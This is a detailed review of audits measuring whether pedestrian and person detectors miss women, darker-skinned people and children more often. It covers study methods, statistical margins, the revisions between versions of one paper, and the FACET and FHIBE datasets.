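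The effect is usually milder for single street images. Li and colleagues' images with labelled pedestrians contain about 3.4 of them on average, so a correlation of 0.1 between detection results in the same image would widen the margins of error by about 11%. When both groups appear in the same images, some of the difficulty they share cancels out when the gap is calculated.

Auditors can avoid estimating the correlation by using a cluster bootstrap. A program repeatedly draws whole videos at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap each time. The range containing the middle 95% of the results is the margin. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), a medical imaging study, used this method as a check, resampling 273 groups of video frames instead of the 681 individual images. With staged footage of wheelchair users, auditors would naturally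 resample by volunteer.

### Separating the group from the circumstances

A gap too large to be due to chance may still come from where and when people were photographed. For example, one group may have been farther from the camera or more often behind parked cars.

The most direct check is to compare people in similar circumstances. Wilson and colleagues removed partly hidden people and then compared day and night separately. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their tests on pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall, and none of the average posture gaps changed by more than 1.5 points. However, every split shrinks the sample. Wilson and colleagues had only 15 darker-skinned people at night, too few to conclude much about the effect of darkness. Matching also can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as a coat that blends into the wall behind it.

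Simulation gives the auditor much more control. Pathiraja and colleagues could send the same figure through the same town in clear weather and in four levels of fog. But their simulator offered only 50 pedestrian figures, almost all fully clothed, and they used a single figure for each skin tone. A difference in detection between two such figures could come from their shape or clothes rather than their skin tone, and even a thousand images of each would not rule that out. The weather was also sometimes unrealistic, since the cloudy setting darkened the sky but brightened the scene.

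Simulated images also look different from photographs, so *RESFL* (2025), a study of privacy and fairness in training, further trained its detector on 6,000 simulated frames before testing it in the simulator. The results therefore describe the adjusted detector, which may behave differently from the original.

Another option is to edit real images so that only one property changes. Pathiraja and colleagues darkened photographs by multiplying every pixel value by the same factor. The people and scene stay the same, but the edited images lack the noise, headlights and longer exposures of real night images. Image generators can make more complex changes. *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision* (2023) uses one to create sets of images that share a background but differ in a demographic trait. A limitation given in the paper is that the generator may represent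 some groups with little variety.

Changing only one trait in an image is hard. According to *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024), edits meant to change a person's gender can also change clothing, pose and surroundings, often in stereotyped ways. If the detector then misses the edited person, the cause could be bias in the detector or in the editing tool. Editing a smaller area reduces this problem, but *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), which edits only faces, notes that a new face may not fit the unchanged body and clothes. Faces are also tiny in street images, so a face-only edit would test very little of what a person detector uses.

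*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), which proposes edited-image tests, discusses the criticism that race and gender are not single causes that one can switch on and off. This is a serious problem for tests of gender presentation, which consists largely of hair, clothes and posture. If an editor leaves a skirt unchanged, the presentation has not fully changed, but if the editor replaces it with trousers, the test may only measure the effect of the skirt. Edited images are better suited to narrower questions, such as whether a detector misses the same person more often in a long skirt.

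### When to adjust for size

Whether an auditor should adjust for size depends on why one group looks smaller. If women happened to be farther from the camera in one dataset, comparing people at the same distance removes the effect of how the data were collected. But children and wheelchair users look smaller than standing adults at the same distance, so adjusting for height in pixels hides a disadvantage they still face on the street, as a size filter does.

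Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often partly because children's bounding boxes are smaller. Even if size explains the gap, the children are still at greater risk, so a safety audit should report the gap before adjusting for size.

An audit that groups pedestrians by distance may actually be grouping them by their size in the image. Pathiraja and colleagues report that the difference in detection confidence between large and small bodies disappeared for pedestrians close to the car, but they estimated distance from the area of the bounding box. A child has to be closer than an adult to fill the same area, so the result doesn't show that a detector is equally confident about a child and an adult who are both 20 metres away. To test that, an auditor would need the distance in metres, which a simulator or a laser sensor can provide.

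The size-adjusted gap still helps identify the cause. If a detector misses wheelchair users more often than standing people of the same height in pixels, its training may have included too few examples of their shape, and more images of wheelchairs could help. If the gap disappears after the adjustment, a higher-resolution camera may help more.

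## What audits on street images found about gender, skin tone and age

Most of the evidence on whether detectors miss women or dark-skinned people more often on the street comes from three audits. In 2019, Wilson and colleagues tested skin tone, and Brandão tested gender and age, mainly on detectors from before neural networks became standard. Li and colleagues later tested all three traits on eight neural networks. They have published this audit under several titles, and *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) contains the revised results.

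Li and colleagues' 8,311 images come from CityPersons, the separate day and night sets of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K, an American driving dataset. Labellers marked 8,805 people as men and 7,265 as women based on how they looked, and 19,524 as adults and 591 as children. Only the BDD100K images have skin tone labels, for 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people.

The table shows each detector's gaps in percentage points. A positive number means the detector missed women more often than men, dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people, or children more often than adults.

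| Detector | Women, day | Women, night | Dark skin | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | −0.35 | 4.54 | −1.41 | 29.83 |
| RetinaNet | 1.37 | 3.49 | −3.90 | 29.97 |
| Faster R-CNN | −0.07 | 1.66 | −2.62 | 20.82 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 0.10 | 0.76 | −2.17 | 21.44 |
| ALFNet | −0.13 | 6.14 | 1.43 | 16.85 |
| CSP | −0.38 | 5.51 | 3.39 | 12.68 |
| MGAN | 0.81 | 0.17 | 1.94 | 12.95 |
| PRNet | −0.66 | 4.70 | −0.21 | 16.56 |
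| Average | 0.09 | 3.37 | −0.44 | 20.14 |

The first four rows are general object detectors, which missed between 4% and 13% of men and women. The last four are pedestrian-specific detectors, which missed between 30% and 42%. Confidence thresholds may explain part of this difference. The average miss rates over all eight detectors mostly reflect the misses of the pedestrian-specific ones.

### Skin tone

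Wilson and colleagues worked with BDD100K images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They first tried to label everyone's skin tone, but even the same labeller often gave different answers for the same small figure on different occasions, so they kept only people whose bounding box covered at least 10,000 pixels, for example 70 pixels wide and 145 tall. Three crowd workers judged each person in the training images, and a label counted if at least two agreed. The researchers labelled the test images themselves, identifying 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

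The study tested eight publicly available versions of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. When a box needed an overlap score of 0.75 to count as correct, average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people, and all eight versions did worse on darker-skinned people. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the averages were 92.0% and 91.4%, and two of the eight versions did better on darker-skinned people. The paper's introduction describes "uniformly poorer performance" for darker skin, but this is true only of the stricter measures.

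A box of the right size fails the 0.75 mark if it is off to one side by more than a seventh of its width. The detectors therefore seem to have found people in both groups about equally often but drawn less exact boxes around darker-skinned people. This could affect software that estimates a person's position from the box, but much less than a missing box would.

Wilson and colleagues tested several possible causes of the gap. To check whether darker-skinned people were detected less well because they more often stood in crowds, they removed everyone partly hidden. The gap grew slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5 points. To test the effect of time of day, they used a network trained on BDD100K itself. In daytime images, it scored 63.9% for lighter-skinned people and 58.4% for darker-skinned people at the strict mark, a difference close to its overall gap. At night it scored higher for darker-skinned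 people, at 53.2% compared with 41.7%, but only 15 darker-skinned people appeared in those images.

The training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people, so errors on them influenced the network more. To correct for this, Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight of errors on darker-skinned people. The strict score for darker-skinned people rose from 53.5% to 58.3%, but the score for lighter-skinned people also rose, from 59.8% to 63.4%. The gap shrank only from 6.3 to 5.1 points, a change no larger than the variation between training runs.

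A difference in labelling rules could also have contributed. Wilson and colleagues note that boxes in BDD100K often include an umbrella or suitcase, while those in COCO, the collection used to train the eight networks, generally don't. By BDD100K's rules, a network trained on COCO will tend to draw too small a box around someone with a suitcase. If the 100 darker-skinned people happened to carry more things, their scores would fall at the strict mark but hardly change at 0.5. One of the eight networks had a gap of 9.5 points when trained on COCO and 6.3 when trained on BDD100K, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

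Li and colleagues later criticised the audit for using only one dataset, and Pathiraja and colleagues argued that a small set of real images cannot separate skin tone from everything else that differs between people. The small number of people is probably the most serious problem, because Wilson and colleagues estimated a possible error of 17 points for 100 people, which is larger than the gap they found.

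Li and colleagues reused existing skin tone labels for BDD100K, and their counts exactly match those of Wilson and colleagues' training images, so their results don't provide evidence from a second place. But this gave them almost eight times as many dark-skinned people, and they measured miss rates directly, at an overlap of 0.5.

At that pass mark, dark-skinned people were at no clear disadvantage. The four general detectors missed 6.2% of light-skinned and 3.6% of dark-skinned people on average. Three of them, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, missed light-skinned people more often by a statistically significant margin. The four pedestrian-specific detectors missed 54.1% of light-skinned and 55.8% of dark-skinned people, and none of them had a statistically significant gap.

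It is unclear why the general detectors missed more light-skinned people. Time of day can't explain it, since the published rates imply that about 15% of each group appeared in night images. Light-skinned people may have been farther from the camera or more often partly hidden. The result is consistent with Wilson and colleagues' near-equal scores at 0.5, but it cannot confirm or refute the gap they found in how closely the boxes fit.

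### How the skin tone result changed between versions

The first version of Li and colleagues' paper, from August 2023, reported nearly the opposite. Pathiraja and colleagues cite it by its original title, *Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street*. King's College London's press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), reported that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians and that the bias against dark-skinned people increased significantly in low light.

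News outlets repeated the claim, including Biometric Update in *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions*. In IoT World Today, *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* (Hope, 2023) reported that driverless cars may have more difficulty detecting people with darker skin. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards also lists the study, with an AI-generated summary, *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), that describes detectors as "significantly less accurate" for dark-skinned people.

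In an earlier version of the paper, since revised, two of the eight detectors accounted for nearly 90% of the average skin tone gap of 7.36 percentage points in dry weather. YOLOX missed 33.68% of dark-skinned people and 6.50% of light-skinned people, while RetinaNet missed 33.16% and 8.77%. The other six detectors had an average gap of only 1.2 points. Li and colleagues concluded at the time that one-stage detectors, the type that includes YOLOX and RetinaNet, were especially biased against dark-skinned pedestrians.

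In the revised table for the same weather, YOLOX misses 3.47% of dark-skinned people and 4.19% of light-skinned people, and RetinaNet misses 3.81% of dark-skinned people and 6.56% of light-skinned people. The average gap for the other six detectors barely changes, at 1.1 points. The original finding disappeared because these two detectors' results on dark-skinned people changed.

A switch to larger networks could explain part of the change. The revised text specifies the largest version of YOLOX, and YOLOX's miss rate for men in dry weather also fell, from 27.5% to 9.6%. But a larger network should help both skin tone groups, whereas the miss rate fell by 30 percentage points for dark-skinned people and by only 2 for light-skinned people. An error in the first run or its scoring would fit these numbers better, although the tables can't prove there was one.

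The revised figures do not support the claim about darkness either. At night, the revised average miss rates are 47.17% for light-skinned people and 44.01% for dark-skinned people. These averages are based on few people. All eight night-time miss rates for dark-skinned people correspond to whole numbers out of 119 (2.52% is 3 of 119, and 5.04% is 6 of 119), so the images must have contained about 119 dark-skinned people, along with about 411 light-skinned people. With miss rates near 45%, the margin of error on a gap between groups of these sizes is about 10 points.

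The labels are also a problem at night, because a person with dark skin in an unlit part of the street, the case that worries people most, would probably not have received one.

The revised paper is inconsistent about skin tone. Its introduction still lists skin tone among the "significant" biases, just before giving the average gap as 0.44 points. Later work by Pathiraja and colleagues repeats the first version's claim that detectors miss people with darker skin more often.

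### Gender by day and at night

Brandão did not expect a gender gap in body detection and included gender mainly as a contrast to the audits of face software. The photographs came from the INRIA Person Dataset and show people in streets and other urban places, but they were not taken from a car. Of the 33 detection methods, 24 missed women more often than men. The average gap was 1 percentage point and was not statistically significant.

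This audit was unlikely to detect a small gap between women and men. About 218 of the 589 labelled people were women, so at a miss rate of 20% the margin of error on the gap for any one method was about 7 percentage points. The gap also varied widely between methods, which the average doesn't show. The method with the lowest overall miss rate missed women almost twice as often as men, although with so few people that could be chance.

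Li and colleagues tested detectors on more than 30 times as many women. In daytime images, the eight detectors missed 17.24% of men and 17.32% of women on average. Neither CityPersons nor the daytime EuroCity images showed a significant gender gap. When the daytime images from all the sets were combined, only RetinaNet had a gap larger than expected from chance, at 1.37 points.

At night, the eight detectors missed an average of 33.20% of men and 36.57% of women. Each one missed women more often, and the gap was significant for all but Cascade R-CNN and MGAN. The relative gap was larger for the better detectors. The four general detectors missed 7.9% of men and 10.5% of women, so women were about a third more likely to be missed. With the pedestrian-specific detectors, women were 7% more likely to be missed.

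Most of these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Even a mild correlation between people in the same image would make Faster R-CNN's result borderline, but the other five significant gaps would probably remain significant. However, the detectors were all tested on the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

Judging from the published rates, the night images included about 1,702 people labelled as men and 1,583 labelled as women. Nearly four fifths of them came from the night-time EuroCity images, in which all eight detectors also missed women more often than men. The difference was smaller in BDD100K, which mixes day and night images. The night-time gap therefore mainly reflects one project's footage of seven European cities, and another set of night images could easily give a different figure.

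### Possible causes of the night-time gap

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to low light. But darkness makes everyone harder to detect, and men's average miss rate also nearly doubled at night. Darkness can produce a gap only if it combines with some difference between the men and women in the images, such as their clothes, their size or where they were standing.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of lighting by converting the images to grey and grouping them into three levels of contrast, which is how widely the brightness of the pixels varies. The lower the contrast, the more the detectors tended to miss women compared with men. This measure covers the whole image, including the sky and headlights, so it doesn't show how well a person stood out from the background. Many of the low-contrast images may also have been taken at night, in which case this test partly repeats the night-time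 result.

Rainy images offer a rough check on whether the gap widens in any difficult image. In rain, the detectors' average miss rate rose for both men and women, and was 2.20 points higher for men. The rainy images included only about 228 men and 174 women, so the margin of error is about 9 points, and the result doesn't rule out a gap like the one at night.

Clothing is a plausible explanation. A dark coat may be easy to see against a bright street by day and nearly invisible at night, so differences between men's and women's clothes could affect detection only after dark. None of the three audits recorded clothing. Pathiraja and colleagues deliberately compared three male and three female figures in similar clothes in their driving simulator. The largest difference in recall they report was 4.7 points in clear conditions and 2.3 in the thickest fog, and they concluded that gender had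 little effect.

The small gap in the simulator is consistent with clothing being the cause, but it is equally consistent with gender presentation having no effect in daylight, which Li and colleagues also found. Pathiraja and colleagues tested gender in fog but not at night, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. They say they lacked the data to test the same person in different clothes.

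Women are also shorter than men on average, so at the same distance they fill fewer pixels. Height alone can't explain the gap at night, because the height difference is the same by day, when the average detection gap was close to zero. But it could contribute if small figures are especially hard to detect in the dark. Distance could also contribute if the women in the night images were farther from the car. Li and colleagues compared the box sizes of children and adults but not those of men and women. Their labels are public, so another researcher could test whether size matters by comparing detection of men and women of equal height in pixels.

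Another possible cause is the labelling, since many people in the night-time EuroCity images have no gender label. A labeller can recognise a dim figure as female from a skirt or long hair, but may leave an equally dim figure in trousers and a short jacket unlabelled. Hard-to-see people would then make up a larger share of the women in the comparison than of the men, and the measured gap would be too large. If labellers more often marked dim figures as "male" by default, the measured gap would be too small.

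*Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors* describes a method for computer-generated images that separates poor visibility from faults in the detector. It trains a classifier to predict who should be detectable, using only visibility factors such as contrast and how much of the body is hidden. It then looks for people the detector misses even though the classifier predicts they are detectable. If women at night were overrepresented among these people, the detector's training data would be a more likely cause than the light. The method needs detailed information about every figure, which is easy to obtain for generated images but not for photographs.

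Li and colleagues suggest brightening images and raising their contrast before detection to improve overall accuracy and fairness, but they did not test this on the women their detectors missed. Whether it would help depends on why the detectors missed them. Brightening can help if the image contains detail that the network fails to use, but it cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded.

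### Children compared with adults

The gaps by age were by far the largest in these audits. In Brandão's test, 27 of the 33 methods missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 best performers. The gap averaged 4 percentage points across all methods and 7 points across the best 24. The gap was statistically significant, although only about 40 of the people were children.

The detection methods Brandão audited are now mostly obsolete. Nearly all relied on hand-designed features, such as edge directions, and only two were neural networks. These two had an average age gap of 11 points, the largest of any classifier type, but two methods are too few to generalize about neural networks.

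Li and colleagues found that the age gap persists in neural networks. All eight detectors missed children more often than adults in all four sets of images, and 30 of those 32 gaps were significant. The average gap was 20.14 points, about six times the night-time gender gap. Unlike the gender gap, the age gap was large both by day and at night.

The detectors with low overall miss rates had the largest relative gaps. Faster R-CNN missed 5% of adults and 26% of children, about five times the rate. CSP missed 38% of adults and 50% of children. A buyer who looks only at overall accuracy would be right to prefer Faster R-CNN, which is also better at finding children, but would have little idea from its overall miss rate how often it misses them. In a similar case Brandão describes, the best-performing method had a large age gap but still found children more often than the next-best method.

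Li and colleagues write that darkness increases the bias against children. The average gap in miss rates between children and adults rose from 22.45 percentage points by day to 25.48 at night. But the night-time percentages imply a sample of only 71 children, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points for a single detector, so a change of 3 points could easily be chance. In relative terms, the gap shrank. Children were 2.2 times as likely as adults to be missed by day and 1.7 times at night, because the miss rate for adults rose proportionally more.

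Size probably explains much of the gap between children and adults. Li and colleagues showed that children tend to have smaller bounding boxes, as do the people missed by all eight detectors. They did not compare children with adults of the same size in the image, so their results don't show how much of the gap is due to size. Children also run, crouch and bend down more often, as Brandão points out, and they are rare in the images used to train detectors.

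In Pathiraja and colleagues' simulations, the detector was worse at finding figures with small bodies at every level of fog, which supports the idea that size affects detection. The largest difference in recall between body sizes was 9.5 points in clear conditions, about twice the largest difference they found for gender. It fell to 5.0 points in the thickest fog, but recall was lower for everyone in fog, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that children were safer.

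### Newer detectors and other sensors

All eight detectors in Li and colleagues' audit date from 2021 or earlier, so their gaps may not carry over to current models. No street audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the comparisons by gender and skin tone. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested more recent detectors in 2025, but they compared people by posture and by which parts of the body were hidden. An independent replication would be valuable even on the same images, because YOLOX's results changed between versions of a single paper.

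The audits also tested only ordinary cameras. Brandão points out that many self-driving cars use lidar, which needs its own study because its training data can be unbalanced too. Lidar supplies its own laser light, so it might shrink or eliminate gaps caused by poor street lighting, but probably not those caused by body size, since fewer laser pulses hit a child than an adult at the same distance.

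Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light, so skin colour and street lighting should matter less for finding a body. Gaps in detection between groups should therefore be smaller, but this needs to be tested. Clothing could still matter, because a thick coat hides much of a person's heat, and a person may stand out less against a road that the sun has warmed.

There seem to be no published tests that compare lidar or thermal person detectors by gender or skin tone. The nearest evidence on skin tone comes from *Equitable non-contact infrared thermography after solar loading using deep learning* (2023), which examines temperature readings, not person detection, after people have been in the sun. Its volunteers came from a university campus and don't represent society as a whole, a limitation stated in the paper. A small error in measured skin temperature could matter when screening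 people for fever, but it would rarely stop a detector from distinguishing a warm person from a cool street.

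## What audits on everyday photographs found about gender and skin tone

People in street images are often small, dim or half hidden. Everyday photographs, such as those posted online, show people larger and more clearly, so labellers can record more about them. Audits on these photographs also include many more dark-skinned people than the street audits did. The results only partly apply to street scenes, because a guitarist photographed from three metres away is far easier to detect than a pedestrian across a dark junction.

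Most of these audits report average recall, which is the share of people found, averaged over ten pass marks for overlap from 0.5 to 0.95. A detector that found everyone, always with an overlap of 0.82, would pass seven of the ten marks and score 70%. A detector that scores 80% may therefore have missed far fewer than 20% of people, because boxes that fit a little loosely also lower the score.

### Missing boxes and more careful labels

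An audit can count a missed person only if the ground truth includes that person. In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), Schumann, Ricco and colleagues found that the annotations in Open Images, a collection of about 9 million photographs, often left people out. Software proposed labels for each photograph, and human labellers confirmed or rejected them. In the training images, labellers then drew boxes only for the most specific confirmed labels. If a photograph of men and women had the labels "person" and "woman", labellers boxed only the women. In one photograph, they boxed the men in uniform but not the woman beside them.

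Schumann and colleagues had labellers draw a box around every person in 100,000 of the photographs. About 30% of the photographs gained at least one box. The number of boxes rose by 32% for feminine-looking people and 21% for masculine-looking people, so the original labels had probably missed a larger share of feminine-looking people. The researchers warn that a detector trained on incomplete labels may miss the same kinds of people, but they did not train one to test this.

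The new labels, called MIAP, describe each person as "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown". There is no nonbinary label, because a labeller can't see someone's gender identity. Nearly 40% of the boxes are labelled "unknown", which covers both people too blurry to judge and people whose appearance is ambiguous.

Participants in Casual Conversations, a pair of video collections, described themselves instead. The first has 3,011 participants from five US cities, who gave their age and gender. The second has 5,567 participants from seven countries and also records self-reported disability. However, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that people in the second collection face the camera, mostly indoors, with only their head and shoulders in view. Such videos are useful for testing face software,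 but not whether a detector finds whole bodies.

### FACET: skin tone in ten steps

Gustafson and colleagues at Meta built FACET by searching a large photograph collection for people in 52 roles, such as nurse, guitarist or backpacker. Labellers drew boxes around about 50,000 people who fitted one of the roles. The researchers dropped photographs with more than five people who fitted a role, so FACET contains few labelled crowds.

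The labellers came from the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan. Three of them judged each person's skin tone, and each chose at least two neighbouring steps on the ten-step Monk scale, so one person can count towards several steps. Even in these clearer photographs, the labellers could not determine a skin tone for 37% of people.

Gustafson and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, one of the detectors from the street audits. They counted every "person" box it produced, including low-scoring boxes. A real system would discard those and miss more people. The table gives the percentage of people missed at two overlap thresholds, calculated from the published recall.

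| Monk skin tone | Missed at 0.5 | Missed at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lightest) | 1.6 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 17.4 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 18.9 |
| 10 (darkest) | 3.5 | 19.6 |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the miss rate barely changed over the first eight skin-tone steps and then rose. People at step 10 were about twice as likely to be missed as people at step 1, although the gap was only 1.9 percentage points. About 1,200 people were labeled step 10 and 4,900 step 1, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (z is about 4). The street audits used only two skin-tone groups, which could have hidden a rise like this.

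At the stricter mark, the gap is 4.6 points. Poorly fitting boxes therefore seem to account for more of the skin tone gap than people with no box, as in Wilson and colleagues' much smaller street audit.

Gustafson and colleagues also compared the three lightest steps with the three darkest among people with the same hair type. At the 0.75 mark, the detector found 87.8% of lighter-skinned and 77.5% of darker-skinned bald people. The gap was about 9 points for people with dreadlocks and 6 for people with coily hair. For straight, wavy and curly hair, it was 1 point or less in either direction.

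At 0.5, by contrast, the detector found darker-skinned people slightly more often than lighter-skinned people in every hair group except bald people. Among bald people, it found 99.0% of those with lighter skin and 96.7% of those with darker skin. The overall disadvantage for darker-skinned people at 0.5 must therefore come largely from bald people and from people with no hair type label, for example because a hat covered their hair. A dark, hairless head may be hard to separate from a dark background, but the comparison doesn't show whether that is the cause. FACET includes labels for the lighting on each person, so another researcher could check.

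### FHIBE: paid volunteers who describe themselves

FACET's labels are guesses, and the people in its photographs never agreed to take part in an audit. Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI tried to avoid both problems with FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas. Companies that recruit online workers asked adults to submit up to ten photographs of themselves, including old ones. Everyone pictured had to sign a consent form, and anyone can withdraw later without returning the payment. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage for the estimated time.

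The researchers collected 28,703 photographs for about $308,500 and kept just over a third of them. They spent roughly another $450,000 on checks, legal services and a data platform. They discarded most of the rejected photographs because of problems with quality or paperwork. They also removed 3,848 because the person submitting them might not have been the person pictured. In a closer check of 400 of the remaining people, they found 14 whose photographs were already online, which suggests that a few of the self-reported labels came from someone other than the person pictured.

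Participants reported their pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns instead of gender because people usually share them publicly, so publishing them is less risky for transgender participants. They asked for ancestry by world region because racial categories vary between countries. Skin tone remained difficult to measure, even with self-reports. According to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), the submitted skin tone labels matched the project reviewers' judgement in only about half of a sample of 500 photographs.

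FHIBE also had an optional question about disability, with answers such as difficulty walking, seeing or hearing. The researchers published only totals, to protect participants' privacy. An outside auditor can't tell which photographs show someone who has difficulty walking, and so can't use FHIBE to compare miss rates by disability.

The participants do not represent the world's population. All had to pass a short English test, and residents of mainland China and four US states could not take part. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that younger adults and people with African or Asian ancestry are over-represented, while people with lighter skin are under-represented.

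People are also easier to detect in these photographs than in typical street images. Each photograph contains one or two participants, usually near the centre and close to the camera. The researchers used an image generator to paint over strangers in the background. They found no significant change in detection after this editing, but it leaves no crowds in which a detector could miss someone.

### Opposite results for skin tone

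Xiang and colleagues tested four COCO-trained detectors on FHIBE and three older collections. On FACET, average recall was 1 to 2 points lower for the darkest skin than for the lightest, which agrees with what Gustafson and colleagues found. On FHIBE, average recall was 3 to 5 points higher for the darkest of six skin tones than for the lightest.

The researchers looked for other differences between the photographs that could explain this conflict. They found that Faster R-CNN's detections depended strongly on how much of the body was visible. When they compared only photographs with many visible body points, such as elbows and knees, the skin tone differences were no longer statistically significant. This supports body visibility as an explanation, but the smaller sample could have hidden a small remaining gap.

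Location probably affects the results too. Nearly 45% of FHIBE's photographs come from Africa, and according to the supplement, the models did especially well on photographs from Angola. People in those photographs tended to be closer to the camera, nearer the centre and less hidden than, for example, people in photographs from Morocco. If many of the darkest-skinned participants took pictures like these, the models would do well on them for reasons unrelated to skin tone.

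FACET's opposite result could have a similar cause, since nobody has matched its light-skinned and dark-skinned people by distance, pose and lighting. Its finding about the darkest skin is a good reason for a closer test, but it doesn't prove that skin tone itself causes misses. FHIBE does not rule out such an effect, because easier photographs could hide it.

### How large the gender gap is

The table shows the gender gap in average recall for the same four detectors, in percentage points. A positive number means lower recall for women or feminine-looking people. The gaps are calculated from the supplement's rounded scores, so each could be off by up to a point.

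| Collection | DETR | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR | DDOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (perceived gender) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| FACET (perceived presentation) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FHIBE (she or he pronouns) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| MIAP (perceived presentation) | −6 | −2 | −4 | −4 |

In three collections, the detectors did slightly worse on women or feminine-looking people. On MIAP, all four detectors did better on feminine-looking people, and for every detector except Faster R-CNN, the gap was larger than in any other collection. The MIAP result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the test covered about 14,000 feminine-looking and 22,000 masculine-looking people. Every test used the same detectors, so the reversal must come from the photographs or their labels. Masculine-looking people in MIAP may more often appear in the background or in groups such as sports teams, but the published scores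 don't separate these cases.

These figures combine missed people with loosely fitting boxes. Gustafson and colleagues' own gender test helps separate the two, although it covered only people with a hand-checked outline, most of them fully visible. Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each person, missed 0.7% of masculine-looking people and 1.0% of feminine-looking people at the usual overlap threshold. At the stricter threshold of 0.75, it missed 12.0% and 15.3%. Nearly all of the gap at 0.75 therefore came from boxes that met the usual threshold but not the stricter one.

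Loose hair, wide skirts and handbags could make it less clear where the box around a person should end. If these are more common among feminine-looking people, they could explain the results, but neither audit tested this.

The gap comes mostly from loosely fitting boxes, so these tests provide little evidence that detectors miss women in clear photographs. This fits the near-zero average gap that Li and colleagues found in daytime street images. The tests don't explain the larger gap they found at night, because everyday photographs contain few distant people in the dark.

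The combination of gender and skin tone did not produce a large gap in person detection either. Xiang and colleagues compared groups defined by pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone, and ranked the differences between the best and worst group for each task and model. The fifty largest came from face detection and from outlining faces or bodies. None came from person detection, so the worst group's median score there was at most about 11% below the best group's. The comparison excluded groups with fewer than ten people, so larger gaps could exist in rarer groups.

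### Outlines, body points and faces

Segmentation software outlines the exact pixels that belong to a person, which a robot might use to judge the space around them. The gender gap in segmentation is similar to the gap in box detection. In Gustafson and colleagues' test of Mask R-CNN, average recall was 1.4 points lower for feminine-looking people when the model drew outlines and 2.7 points lower when it drew boxes. On FHIBE, three segmentation models scored 1 to 2 points lower for people who use she/her pronouns.

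Whether an audit finds a gender gap can depend on what the software has to outline. *Segment Anything* (2023), the Meta paper that introduced the photographs FACET uses, tested its model on people labelled in MIAP. The model outlined whole people about equally well regardless of gender presentation, but it outlined clothing better for masculine-looking people. A gap in outlining clothing doesn't imply a gap in detecting people, which is a separate task.

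Pose estimation, which marks body points such as elbows and ankles, showed almost no gap. On FHIBE, three models placed 98% to 99% of the points correctly, both for people who use she/her pronouns and for people who use he/him. This test can't show how often software misses people, because each image is already cropped around a person. It is also lenient, because a point counts as correct if it is within half a head length of the true position.

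On FHIBE, all four person detectors scored higher for people who use he, but two face detectors scored 2 to 3 points higher for people who use she. Xiang and colleagues traced part of the face detection gap for one detector, RetinaFace, to people with no visible hair. Among people who use he, this often meant baldness, which made the face harder to find, while among people who use she it usually meant close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear.

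Skin tone results also differ between faces and bodies. All four person detectors tested on FHIBE did better on darker skin. On the same dataset, MTCNN, an older face detector, scored 63% for the darkest skin and 68% for the lightest, while RetinaFace scored 80% for both. Moussi and colleagues, whose WIDER-FAIR dataset covers only faces, found that a YOLOv5 model detected the faces of Black people less well. Face detection results therefore can't show whether a camera will detect the same people's bodies.

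### Newer models that search for a description

The four person detectors in the FHIBE tests date from 2021 or earlier. No audit from 2026 seems to repeat these comparisons on current detectors such as YOLO26.

Little evidence exists, too, about models that combine images and language, which can search a photograph for whatever a user describes. Gustafson and colleagues tested one, Detic, by asking it to find people in particular roles. At the usual overlap threshold, it found 55% of younger backpackers but only 35% of older ones, while it found older trumpeters more often than younger ones. These figures are not typical, because the researchers picked roles with especially large differences between age groups. A miss could also mean that Detic found the person but did not recognise them as a backpacker, which would not matter for a system that only needs to find people.

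Xiang and colleagues tested two other models of this type, CLIP and BLIP-2, on describing people rather than finding them. CLIP often assigned the wrong gender to people whose hair did not fit a stereotype, such as men with long hair. A detector built on such a model might still find these people reliably, since it can detect a person without identifying their gender. Testing whether it does would require bounding boxes and miss rates, as with any other detector.

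### Nonbinary and transgender people

FHIBE participants can choose they/them, ze/zir or "none of the above", and can choose more than one set of pronouns. The published results cover only she and he. The collection contains 10,941 appearances of participants, counting a photograph of two people twice. The she and he groups together have 10,862, so at least 79 appearances are of people who chose neither, including anyone who preferred not to answer. At the average of 5.5 appearances per person, that would be about 14 people.

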